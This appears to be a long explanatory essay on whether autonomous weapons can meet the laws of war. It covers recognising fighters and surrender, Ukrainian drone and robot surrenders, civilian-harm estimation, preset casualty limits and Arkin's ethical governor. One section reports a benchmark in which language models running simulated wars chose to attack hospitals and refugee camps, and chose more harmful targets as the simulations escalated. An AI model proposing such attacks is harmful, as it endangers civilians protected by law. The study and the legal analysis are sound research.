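The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. A drone that kills civilians in a city leaves witnesses, and investigators can collect the wreckage. If the same drone dives into an empty field or destroys the lorry it was sent to find, the other side may never learn that it was autonomous.

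Patriot comes closest to having both numbers. Its batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and shot down two friendly aircraft. Over 41,000 sorties, that is about one wrongful shootdown per 20,000, or 0.005%. But only nine of the eleven real objects were missiles, so precision was about 82%. The first figure is crude, since many sorties never came near a battery and others passed several. Still, the gap between the two figures has the same cause as in the invented crowd of 1,000 people.

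Ukraine could have learned little from a trial of ten drones, even if it had gone perfectly. A weapon that picked the wrong target a quarter of the time would still get all ten right in about one in 18 such trials.

The causes of the failures are better established than their frequency. Both Patriot shootdowns began with a false alarm, an error that researchers can count when they test recognition software. The three people in Zaporizhzhia died because a drone hit a wall, so the error rate of its recognition software would not include their deaths.

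## Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian or a soldier who has surrendered?

Even software that found every person in a street would not show which of them the user may lawfully attack. That depends on what people are doing, why, and whether they can still fight, and a camera does not record these things as directly as it records a gun barrel. Whether a civilian who steals weapons from a base is protected from attack depends on motive alone. The only evidence of it may be an earlier conversation or a later sale, which a weapon overhead cannot detect. The ICRC accepts that people already find such judgements hard.

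In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the ethicist Nathan Wood (2026) lists other conduct that can amount to direct participation in hostilities: keeping lookout, calling in mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to a fighting unit, and laying roadside bombs. From the air, these look like standing around, making a phone call, carrying a box, and digging. Civilians who participate directly regain their protection from attack when they stop. Opponents may attack regular fighters in organised armed groups even when they are doing nothing hostile, but it is no easier to see that someone belongs to such a group than to see why they are digging or making a call.

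*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) bases much of its case against autonomous weapons on the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians. Fighters in many recent wars wear no uniform, so soldiers have to identify them by their conduct, which often means judging their intentions. The report gives the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier when their frightened mother runs up, shouting at them to stop. The soldier could see that she is afraid and the children are playing, and hold fire. A weapon in the soldier's place might detect only someone running at it and two people with guns.

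The organisation also argued that a machine without emotions cannot work out what people intend, and that no technical fix could change this. It cited the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, but Wood points out that their conclusion was milder. They warned against optimism about robots among non-combatants "until much more progress is made".

The stronger claim now looks doubtful. Software can learn what frightened people look like without feeling fear, and vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary words, can often describe a family scene correctly from clear, close footage. But the example shows how much the software would have to get right at once, including the children's ages, the toys and why the woman is running.

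### Recognising surrender

Enemy soldiers are lawful targets until they are hors de combat (out of the fight). They can become so by clearly expressing an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The law prescribes no single sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium regard a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help, which could look like an advance.

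In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) concluded that it might be decades before machines can recognise surrender reliably. He grants that they can already tell a tank from a car, and suggests that a weapon might find soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. It is harder to detect that a soldier has dropped the firearm, left cover and raised both hands, because the software must recognise actions as well as objects.

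The signs of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit, so Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender depends on recognising intentions. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, and to signal this so plainly that the enemy would be unreasonable or negligent to miss it.

Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a violation of the laws of war, and soldiers may sometimes fire on people with raised hands if they have good reason to expect a trick. If a weapon always spared people with raised hands, enemy soldiers could raise their hands whenever it approached and resume fighting when it left. The weapon also cannot take prisoners. Sparrow notes that soldiers who surrendered to it, with no enemy troops near enough to collect them, would be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. Each side might then come to treat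 every surrender to a machine as a trick.

Sparrow considers several ways round the problem:

- **A person approves every strike.** This requires a radio link and enough time, and the main attraction of autonomous weapons is that they can do without both.
- **The weapon strikes only people who are firing.** They have clearly not surrendered, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when the weapon was near.
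- **Soldiers carry electronic surrender beacons.** Ships, aircraft and tanks could perhaps carry them, but hardly every infantry soldier, let alone every militia member. A soldier who had lost the beacon could surrender only if the weapon also recognised the older signs.
- **Armies use the weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise.** Tank crews who surrender typically turn the turret to the rear, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. Sparrow thinks this option the most promising, though it would rule out much of land warfare.

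If a weapon cannot recognise surrender, the risk that it will kill people who have surrendered grows with the time it operates without human control. A heavy torpedo may run for 40 minutes, and the target ship's crew might surrender in that time. Sparrow calls their deaths in that case a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a lawful target when the attacker fired. He describes the torpedo as being on a tight leash. An undersea drone that hunts warships across a wide area is on a long leash, and the person who releases it can have little idea which ships will have surrendered by the time it finds them.

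Sparrow was undecided about weapons that might strike months after release. He thought a commander could perhaps accept responsibility for a low enough chance of hitting a crew that had surrendered, but it still seemed wrong to release a weapon that would strike whether or not its target had given up. The risk also grows with the number of possible targets. If a weapon could strike any of 50 units, and each has a 1% chance of surrendering before the strike, the chance that at least one will have surrendered is about 39%. On the ICRC's view that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, the user has to allow for all 50.

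### How well can software read posture and weapons?

Wood thinks Sparrow and other critics ask for more than the law requires. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the enemy does not have to guess what the soldier intends. The usual gestures of surrender also leave the soldier less able to fight. Wood says machines can reliably recognise patterns such as laying down arms and raising the hands, and that some weapons already do.

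The evidence that machines can make these distinctions is thin. Wood cites reports that certain South Korean sentry guns "are claimed" to give spoken warnings and recognise several signs of surrender, but the claim comes without a measured error rate. The task is also easier for a fixed gun that covers familiar ground and can call out to people than for a drone flying over a battlefield.

Distance makes it much harder to tell a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier. From 100 metres up, a person covers only a few pixels, and raising both arms may change one or two of them. A drone can fly closer, but it then has less time before impact and is easier to shoot down.

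The software must also follow movement, since a single picture may not show whether someone is raising or lowering a rifle. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), Matta and colleagues showed vision-language models short clips and asked whether each was playing forwards or backwards. Most models did little better than guessing. Even the best was far behind people on actions done by hand, which people judge almost instantly. The clips showed everyday scenes, and developers have since released better models. But this weakness matters for recognising surrender, because a clip of someone laying down a rifle, played backwards, shows someone picking one up.

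A machine can also mistake a harmless object for a weapon. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's crisp packet as a gun. Security staff looked at the picture and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and called for help, and armed police handcuffed the boy. An autonomous weapon would have struck without a person checking the picture first.

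Armed robots at the front already carry some recognition software. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault* describes a ground robot, armed with a machine gun, whose software can detect, acquire and track targets by itself. These functions help the robot aim, but recognizing whether a person has surrendered is a separate and much harder problem.

### Would such a weapon deny quarter?

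The ICRC holds that users of an autonomous weapon must complete their legal assessment when they activate it. They can do that only if the target's legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. A tank will probably still be a military objective in an hour, but a soldier can become protected within seconds, and no general target profile can include every sign of that change. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a treaty to ban this use.

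More seriously, the ICRC thinks using a weapon that cannot recognise a clear surrender, or an enemy who is helpless from wounds, may amount to denying quarter, depending on how and where people use it. Denying quarter means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids it. The risk is greatest when such weapons are used in large numbers, as in swarms, because many of the strikes would probably hit soldiers already out of the fight.

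A soldier who surrenders has to survive every weapon that arrives, so the danger grows with the number of weapons. Suppose each drone recognises surrender nine times out of ten, and ten drones reach the same soldier one after another. If their errors are independent, the soldier has about a 35% chance of being spared by all ten. Drones with the same software would tend to make the same errors, which improves those odds because if one drone recognises a gesture, the others probably will too. But a soldier whose gesture the software misreads would then have almost no chance of being spared.

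*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), which calls for new law, quotes the drone maker Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything will be dead" in the chosen area. His remark comes uncomfortably close to describing a fight without survivors, but it was a boast, and the reported results of the trial were far more modest.

Wood replies that distinction applies to attacks and not to weapons. Bombs and rifles cannot tell people apart either, so the people who use them have to choose where and when to use them. On this view, a weapon that recognises only human shapes may be lawful where the user can expect to find only enemy combatants, but unlawful in a town.

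Wood takes this further by imagining a command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian staff usually inside. An attacker could bomb it and kill everyone, or send in an autonomous drone that recognises uniforms and guns but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The drone would probably kill three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that if bombing the centre is lawful, using the drone must be too, since it would kill fewer people.

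One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner as a bystander, whereas the drone selects the cleaner and fires. Wood answers that only people can attack in the legal sense, and the person who sent the drone directed it at the command centre. The ICRC counts each selection and strike as an attack, which the user launches by activating the weapon, so by its count the shot at the cleaner is an attack on a civilian, even though nobody wanted it. The disagreement is largely about what counts as one attack, and better recognition software would not settle it.

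Wood concedes in a note that a weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy combatant would be unlawful under Article 40. Autonomous weapons therefore arguably need at least minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless the user deploys them so that the problem cannot arise. For example, a weapon used for only a single strike cannot attack again and kill the people it wounded.

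### A trench and a street

Suppose an army is about to assault a trench held by 20 uniformed soldiers, with no civilians for miles. It first sends ten autonomous drones that dive on anything human-shaped. If all ten arrive within a few seconds of each other, the attack resembles an artillery salvo. Someone can check just before launch that nobody is surrendering, and there is little time for that to change, so Wood's argument works well here.

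Now suppose the drones arrive one a minute. By the time the fourth reaches the trench, several defenders are badly wounded and one has climbed out with raised hands. The remaining drones would be as likely to dive on these people as on anyone still fighting, and perhaps more likely, because the wounded cannot reach cover and the person surrendering has left it. The user could have foreseen this before launch. Wood's concession covers this case, so Wood and the ICRC agree more here than their general positions suggest.

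They still differ on how good the weapon's recognition has to be. Wood applies the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, which judges combatants by the information reasonably available to them. Infantry clearing a trench are legally expected to notice that an enemy is helpless, because they can hear screams and look at someone before firing, but a pilot in a fast jet is not. Wood says that what is expected of an autonomous weapon depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

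The user of a drone hovering five metres above the trench with a good camera would then have something like an infantry soldier's duty, while the user of a cheaper drone with a coarse heat sensor would have a lesser one. An army could reduce its legal duties by buying worse sensors. The duty to choose the less harmful weapon does not clearly prevent this, because Article 57 covers incidental harm to civilians, and the people at risk in the trench are soldiers. Wood insists that a weapon's limits never excuse its user and only restrict the missions it may be used for. But Wood would also allow very limited weapons on missions important enough to justify the risk, and commanders are likely to consider many missions important enough.

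Wood finds the street case harder, because militia members there are fighting in ordinary clothes among residents. A drone that attacked any human shape would be unlawful, as Wood would agree. One that attacked anyone carrying a rifle would be little better, because civilians in a civil war may need to carry weapons. Wood suggests a narrower test of whether a person is armed and is using the weapon in a way that makes them a lawful target, such as aiming it at friendly troops or civilians. Wood thinks a weapon that confirmed both would be unlikely to hit anyone the law protects.

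The two children in Human Rights Watch's example might meet that test if they pointed their toy guns at the soldier. So might a police officer aiming at a robber, or a shopkeeper holding off looters. Soldiers also make these mistakes, but a soldier who is unsure can shout, wait or move to see better before deciding about that person. The drone's user decided about everyone in the street before it took off. The ICRC has the stronger case here, at least for weapons whose software has not shown a very low error rate in streets like this one.

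### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

People have been surrendering to uncrewed machines for decades. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Failaka Island waved white cloths at an American Pioneer drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns, and its operators saw them on video. In 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier alone in a trench near Bakhmut, had pleaded by gesture with a Ukrainian drone. Its crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone and led him to their lines. He had improvised his gestures, and he was safe only because the people watching worked out what he meant and found a way to answer.

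Several more recent cases involved armed ground robots:

- In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said its drone and robot operators had made Russian troops in Kharkiv Oblast surrender a fortified position. Ukrainian infantry went in only afterwards, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.
- In January 2026, the manufacturer DevDroid released video of three Russians surrendering to one of its Droid TW-7.62 robots. The Week's *Ukrainian robot Droid TW-7.62 capturing Russian soldiers in battle fields* (2026) describes them approaching with raised arms, one of them covered in blood.
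- In October 2026, Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation in the Donbas. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that it included robots with heavy guns, dropped by air more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. Operators controlled them from command centres in Ukrainian-held territory, and the released video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners. CNN could not verify the video or the claims.

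Reports disagree about whether the robot in the January case was autonomous. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) says it was, but Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes it as remotely operated, and The Week also says the capture was remote. "Autonomous" seems to have meant only that no infantry took part. If so, a person was controlling the machine in all three cases, and none of them is evidence that software can recognise surrender. Three people walking towards an armed robot might be coming to disable it rather than to surrender.

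Soldiers may not know that they are surrendering to a machine. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a Ukrainian instructor described Russians who heard a machine gun nearby and gave up, not knowing it was mounted on a robot.

Ukraine also tries to teach Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. Noviny.sk's *Keď sa objaví dron, nemusí útočiť* (2026) reports that its "I Want to Live" project published an animated video explaining the steps. Zhorov (2026) reported for the news site 24 Kanal that three Russians near Pokrovsk followed a drone with a loudspeaker to Ukrainian positions that month. That drone also had a pilot.

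A published procedure should make surrender easier for both pilots and software to recognise, because everyone knows the signs in advance. But a soldier on the ground often cannot tell whether anyone is watching through a drone's camera. If the drone has no radio link and no software for recognising the signs, the surrender will go unnoticed. If that happened often, Russian soldiers would stop trusting the offer, which would hurt Ukraine too. Sparrow points out that surrender also saves lives on the winning side, because troops who expect to die anyway have little reason to stop fighting.

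### What holding fire would cost

The law presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian, but it makes no similar presumption for uniformed soldiers who may have surrendered. Still, Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat in the circumstances, so attackers cannot excuse themselves just by saying they did not notice.

A developer could build a weapon to hold fire whenever the evidence is weak. For wars in which fighters don't wear uniforms, Wood similarly recommends treating everyone as a civilian until they do something clearly hostile. Human soldiers often have to do the same, but a machine can be more patient because nobody on board will die if it waits too long.

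The weapon would therefore miss some targets. The lookout, the person directing mortars by phone and the person burying a bomb would all escape, because none of them aims a gun at anybody. The weapon could still be useful if enemy troops stopped firing whenever it was overhead, but according to Sparrow it could not attack units that were moving or lying in wait. Enemies willing to break the law could also protect themselves by pretending to surrender. Soldiers on a patrol the weapon was covering might die before the software detected a clear enough sign to fire.

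How much a weapon's uncertainty matters depends on its job. A sentry gun at the edge of a base can hold fire and alert a guard, who will decide within a minute or so. A small attack drone with no radio link and 20 minutes of battery can't refer the decision to anyone. If it is still uncertain when the battery runs out, its user loses the drone and the target gets away.

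## Can a machine weigh civilian harm against military gain?

The rule of proportionality can make a strike on a lawful target illegal because of the civilians it would kill, even if the weapon finds exactly the target its user wanted. To apply the rule, someone has to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, then compare the two. Armed forces have turned much of the first estimate into a calculation, but people still do the rest.

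### How armed forces estimate civilian harm

The American procedure is known as collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets it out alongside the rules for no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites. It comes down to five questions:

1. Has the attacker positively identified the target?
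2. Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, reduce the harm and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and does a higher commander have to approve the strike?

Analysts answer the middle three questions in stages. The Department of Defense has five levels of analysis, which run from an initial check to a casualty estimate. Analysts first draw a circle around the aiming point, using a table that shows how far each weapon's effects reach. If nothing civilian is inside the circle, they can stop. Otherwise they try a smaller warhead, a delayed fuse or a different direction of approach. They estimate casualties only if civilians are still within reach.

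Estimating civilian casualties is mostly multiplication. In an invented example, a blast would affect 400 square metres of a block of flats, and half the people in that area would become casualties. The planners' table lists six people per 100 square metres at night and two by day, so planners should expect 12 casualties at night and four by day.

Analysts already have software for estimating civilian harm. A syllabus for their training course from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists a casualty worksheet, tables of effects radii and a software suite among the course materials. An autonomous weapon with a good map could run the same calculation in flight. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law*, an introduction to the legal debate, treats expected collateral damage as relatively objective.

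The result still depends on assumptions that people have chosen. A table of averages can't account for a wedding party or a passing bus. The officers who told the journalist Yuval Abraham about Lavender in 2024 also described how the Israeli army estimated how many people were in a house. Its software took the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that the army believed had left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. But families tend to leave or stay together, so many of those houses would have held either ten people or nobody.

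The American model for estimating civilian deaths can err in either direction. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating it, which would give commanders more freedom where it overestimates deaths and correct it where it underestimates them. A casualty count also omits some of the harm that the law includes. The ICRC says attackers must consider all reasonably foreseeable harm, including indirect effects, however distant or delayed. If a strike on a substation cuts the power to a water plant, people who fall ill a week later count too, even if they were outside the blast area.

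American forces have used the number of civilians a strike is expected to kill to determine who must approve it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two past thresholds, taken from work by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President if planners expected it to kill 30 civilians. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for urban strikes was reportedly 35.

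These numbers are not legal limits. Killing ten civilians to destroy one parked lorry would be excessive, even though ten is well below either threshold, while a strike that killed 40 might be lawful if the military gain were large enough. The Pentagon dropped such thresholds from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without them nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. A 2014 publication by the French joint doctrine centre, CICDE, likewise presents damage estimation as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction on them.

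### Why the last step resists a formula

A formula for proportionality would have to look something like this: an attack is excessive if

*H* > *k* × *A*,

where *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* is the military advantage, and *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Damage estimation supplies a rough value for *H*, at least as far as deaths are concerned. But advantage has no unit. It might consist of a destroyed gun, a day's delay to an enemy column, or the lives of the attacker's own troops. The treaty also gives no value for *k*, so even a perfect measure of advantage would not settle how many civilian lives it was worth.

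People don't agree on *k* either. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian injury and military advantage differently, and proposed asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided. The lawyer and the commander would probably agree about extreme cases, such as 50 civilians killed to hit one rifleman, and software could be made to reject those, but the wide range of cases between the extremes is harder.

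Military advantage also depends on the attacker's wider plan. Suppose a brigade is retreating across a river under artillery fire, and the enemy officers directing the guns are in a command vehicle beside a block of flats. At noon, 300 soldiers are still waiting to cross. The brigade's staff expect that a strike on the vehicle would silence the guns long enough for the soldiers to cross, and would kill about four residents. Many commanders would judge the strike acceptable.

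By one o'clock, the last soldiers are across and out of range, and the brigade has orders to keep retreating. The vehicle is still a lawful target, and the strike would still kill about four of the residents, who remain at home. But it would now gain the brigade little more than one wrecked vehicle, so four deaths would be excessive.

A drone circling overhead would record the same vehicle, the same flats and the same people at both times. The difference is in the brigade's orders and on the far bank of the river, so someone would have to give the drone that information. A good camera might, however, have detected a school bus stopping next to the vehicle. A weapon can therefore track changes in civilian harm more easily than changes in military advantage.

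Lawyers also disagree about how much of a battle to count when judging military advantage. The ICRC lists ten states that, when they joined the treaty, insisted on judging advantage from the attack as a whole rather than from its separate parts, and the United States takes a similar view. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve one defined goal. If an air force sends several loitering munitions against radars to break through an air-defence system, each strike can be judged by its contribution to the breakthrough. But if an autonomous weapon makes several unrelated strikes, each must be justified separately. The weapon would therefore need information on which kind of operation it was part of and whether that operation was still going on.

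### Setting a casualty limit in advance

One answer is for people to do the weighing and give the machine only the result. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, proposed this in *A Reply to the Critics* (2013), a response to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, and developed it with Jeffrey Thurnher in *Out of the Loop* (2013). Schmitt did not expect machines to assess military advantage robustly on their own any time soon. But he thought they could estimate collateral damage as armed forces already do, and compare the estimate with a maximum that people had set beforehand for each type of target. The maximum for a tank, for instance, could rise or fall with the circumstances, and operators could change it during the battle.

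A preset limit on civilian harm removes the need for a general formula, because the commander judges how much harm destroying a tank would justify in this particular battle. Even roboticist Ronald Arkin's proportionality algorithm takes the target's military importance as an input. A preset limit could also save lives. Unlike an artillery shell, which can't be called back, a weapon that counted people again a second before impact could turn away if a family walked into view.

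The main objection is that limits can become outdated. At noon, the commander at the river might send a drone after the command vehicle with a limit of five civilian deaths. The drone might take an hour to find the vehicle, and by then the military advantage that justified the limit might be gone. If the drone estimates four deaths, it will still follow its instructions and strike, because four is below the limit.

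To reduce this risk, the commander could set the limit to expire at half past twelve, but the crossing might finish early or run late. Headquarters could update the limit by radio, but the enemy might jam the link. The commander could also choose a limit low enough to be acceptable all afternoon, perhaps zero, but the drone would then hold fire at noon, when the strike could have saved many of the 300 soldiers.

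A limit of zero expected civilian harm is the only one that stays valid when the military gain changes, because an attack expected to harm no civilians or civilian objects is proportionate however little it gains, as long as the target remains lawful. The ICRC comes close to this limit by proposing a treaty that would restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also holds that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution by themselves, because the attack must still be called off if its expected harm becomes excessive. An assessment made at activation is more likely to become outdated when the weapon operates over a larger area or for longer. Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality*, also favours limits on use, but argues that the weapons are not unlawful in themselves.

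Any limit on civilian harm, including zero, depends on the weapon's count of the people near the target. The detectors tested by Vinaykumar and Kamasani failed at dusk, and a detector that fails this way would count zero civilians in a crowded courtyard. No camera can count people behind walls, so the weapon would have to estimate their number from the table of averages.

A limit for each strike also does not cap total deaths. Ten strikes with a limit of three deaths each could kill 30 civilians, even though destroying the tenth vehicle might bring far less military advantage than destroying the first. A limit on the total would avoid this, but the weapon might use up its allowance on the first targets it found and have none left for a more important one.

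People can apply fixed limits just as mechanically. According to the officers who spoke to Abraham, the Israeli army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant that Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The army denied setting allowances by category, and told the Guardian that its procedures require a separate assessment of advantage and harm for each target. If the officers are right, the army assigned the same value to every junior militant, whether he was firing rockets or had stayed at home for weeks. Neither a person nor a machine can satisfy a rule about the concrete advantage of a particular attack by applying a number fixed for a whole category.

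### A general in a mixed convoy

In July 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published 43 fictional scenarios to help states discuss how the law applies to autonomous weapons. They cover land, sea and air, according to UNIDIR's announcement, *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). Each comes with legal questions but no answers. One scenario in the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) is a good test of preset limits.

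Two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, are at war. The deputy commander of Beta's land forces is directing the fighting from temporary locations and travels among military and civilian vehicles. Alpha's sensors pick up a convoy that may be carrying him. Cloud and low ground interrupt the tracking, and the convoy is approaching a junction where it could split up. Alpha's planners think that his death could disrupt Beta's operations at a critical phase, and that they are unlikely to get better confirmation before the chance is gone.

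One option is an autonomous weapon that follows the convoy and strikes when preset conditions are met. Users of the scenario can then choose an adverse version, in which nobody can see who is in the vehicles and civilian cars keep joining and leaving the convoy. The questions are how to assess the advantage of killing the deputy commander, how to weigh it against the harm to civilians, and what would keep that assessment valid until just before the strike.

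Part of the weighing is arithmetic. Suppose the planners think there is an 80% chance that the target is in the third vehicle of a convoy, and they expect the strike to kill two civilians. The convoy passes under cloud, and when it emerges the weapon can't tell which of two similar vehicles was third. Each vehicle now has a 40% chance of carrying the target. The expected advantage of striking one of them is half what it was, while the expected harm is at least as great, because the wrong vehicle might be full of civilians. A weapon could do this calculation and hold fire below a set probability.

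The weapon could not assess how much the Beta commander's death would still matter. Beta might have moved control of the battle to another headquarters that morning, or the fighting he was directing might have ended. Alpha's staff could learn this from intercepted messages, but the weapon would have the information only if they sent it. Alpha could set the weapon to hold fire whenever a civilian car was within range of the blast. That would protect the people in the car, but it would give an enemy who discovered the setting a reason to travel among civilians, as this commander already does.

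### Language models that choose targets

Orders, plans and intelligence reports are mostly text, so a large language model could in principle read that the brigade had finished crossing the river. The US military is trying out such models as planning aids. One project, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operations plans and test them in simulated wars. Such systems would influence which targets people consider.

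Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how three general-purpose models choose targets. In each simulation, one model ran all six fictional countries in an escalating air conflict that lasted 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30. The list included 15 attacks: five on military targets, five on civilian targets, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which have both military and civilian uses. Each model played 30 simulations, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

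The benchmark counts attacks on civilian targets, which break the rule of distinction, and attacks on dual-use targets, which may be lawful but need a careful proportionality assessment. It also gives each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value, the average death toll of three real attacks from the past ten years. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210.

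| Model | Civilian targets attacked per simulation | Simulations with at least one such attack | Dual-use targets attacked per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations. These attacks were a small share of the 252 actions in a full simulation, about 1.4% even for LLaMA-3.1, but their targets were places like hospitals and refugee camps. The difference in these attacks between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant, while the differences in dual-use attacks were not. The region made little difference to how often the models attacked civilian targets.

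The average casualty value of the civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model on a single decision would miss this trend, which matters for planning tools that advise a staff throughout a crisis. Drinkall contrasts the simulations with a test by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models openly unlawful orders and counted refusals. A model could pass that test and still propose increasingly harmful attacks when nobody had ordered anything illegal.

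Drinkall presents the results as a proof of concept. Attacks made up half the list, which may have led the models to attack more than they otherwise would. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether officers playing the same game would have done better. Developers have since replaced all three models, and an army would probably adapt a model before using it.

The benchmark is also a weak test of proportionality. It gives attacks on military targets no casualty value, so bombing a weapons factory in a crowded district counts as harmless, and none of its measures includes military advantage. A more direct test would be to give a model the river case twice, once with the noon orders and once with the one o'clock orders, and check whether it still recommended the strike.

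## Can the laws of war be written into a weapon's software?

Nothing in Drinkall's simulations stopped a language model from choosing to bomb a hospital. A weapon could instead carry a separate program that checks each proposed attack against written rules before it fires. The fullest attempt to build one is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed with colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology between 2006 and 2009. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army Research Office supported the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant. The team planned to spend a year surveying soldiers, roboticists and policymakers, a year designing the system, and a year building and testing a prototype.

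The work began from the hypothesis that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do. Arkin defends this hypothesis at length in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, has a narrower job. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it can allow, change or block an attack.

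### How the governor decides

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the logic in symbols. ρ stands for the action that the robot's other software proposes, and P for the set of all the actions it could take. Some of the lethal actions in P are unethical, and they form the subset P_l-unethical. The governor has to ensure that

ρ ∉ P_l-unethical,

which means that the proposed action lies outside the unethical subset. If it lies inside, the governor substitutes either an acceptable alternative or the null response, ∅, and the robot holds fire. The governor also tells the operator which rule the proposal would have broken.

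Nobody could list every unethical action in advance, so programmers define them through constraints, which are statements that are true or false of a given situation. The set C_forbidden contains prohibitions from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The set C_obligate contains obligations from the rules of engagement, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The governor permits lethal force only if

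every constraint in C_forbidden is false, and at least one constraint in C_obligate is true.

The robot holds fire by default because it needs at least one obligation before it can attack. It will not attack even a lawful target unless somebody has ordered attacks on targets of that kind. This fits the sensible reading of Payne's rule, since the prohibitions are meant to ensure that the target is lawful, and the obligations that it is intended and authorised.

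One of the prohibitions protects cultural property. In the code, it applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Arkin told Robohub that fairly simple logic was enough for this work because the rules are so explicit in many cases. This coded rule, however, is broader than the treaty, which protects monuments and places of worship from attack but does not by itself forbid attacking soldiers near one. Somebody also has to decide how close to a landmark counts as too close. The broader rule is more cautious, but an enemy who worked it out could protect tanks by parking them beside churches.

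### A convoy beside a hospital

The team tested the prototype in a simulator called MissionLab. In one demonstration, a drone on patrol finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack. There is a hospital to the west of the convoy, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The software then works through six steps:

1. The drone's main software proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy target it identifies.
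2. The governor turns the available information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
3. It checks the prohibitions. Attacking the convoy does not in itself break any of them, though damaging the hospital would.
4. It checks the obligations. "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies, so the attack may go ahead if there is an acceptable way to carry it out.
5. It takes the most effective weapon, a 500-pound bomb, and tries different release points. It rejects those where the blast would damage the hospital, because a prohibition forbids that. It also rejects those where the blast would damage the flats, because the convoy is not important enough to justify so much harm.
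6. It finds a release point that spares both buildings, and permits the attack. The people in the taxi may die.

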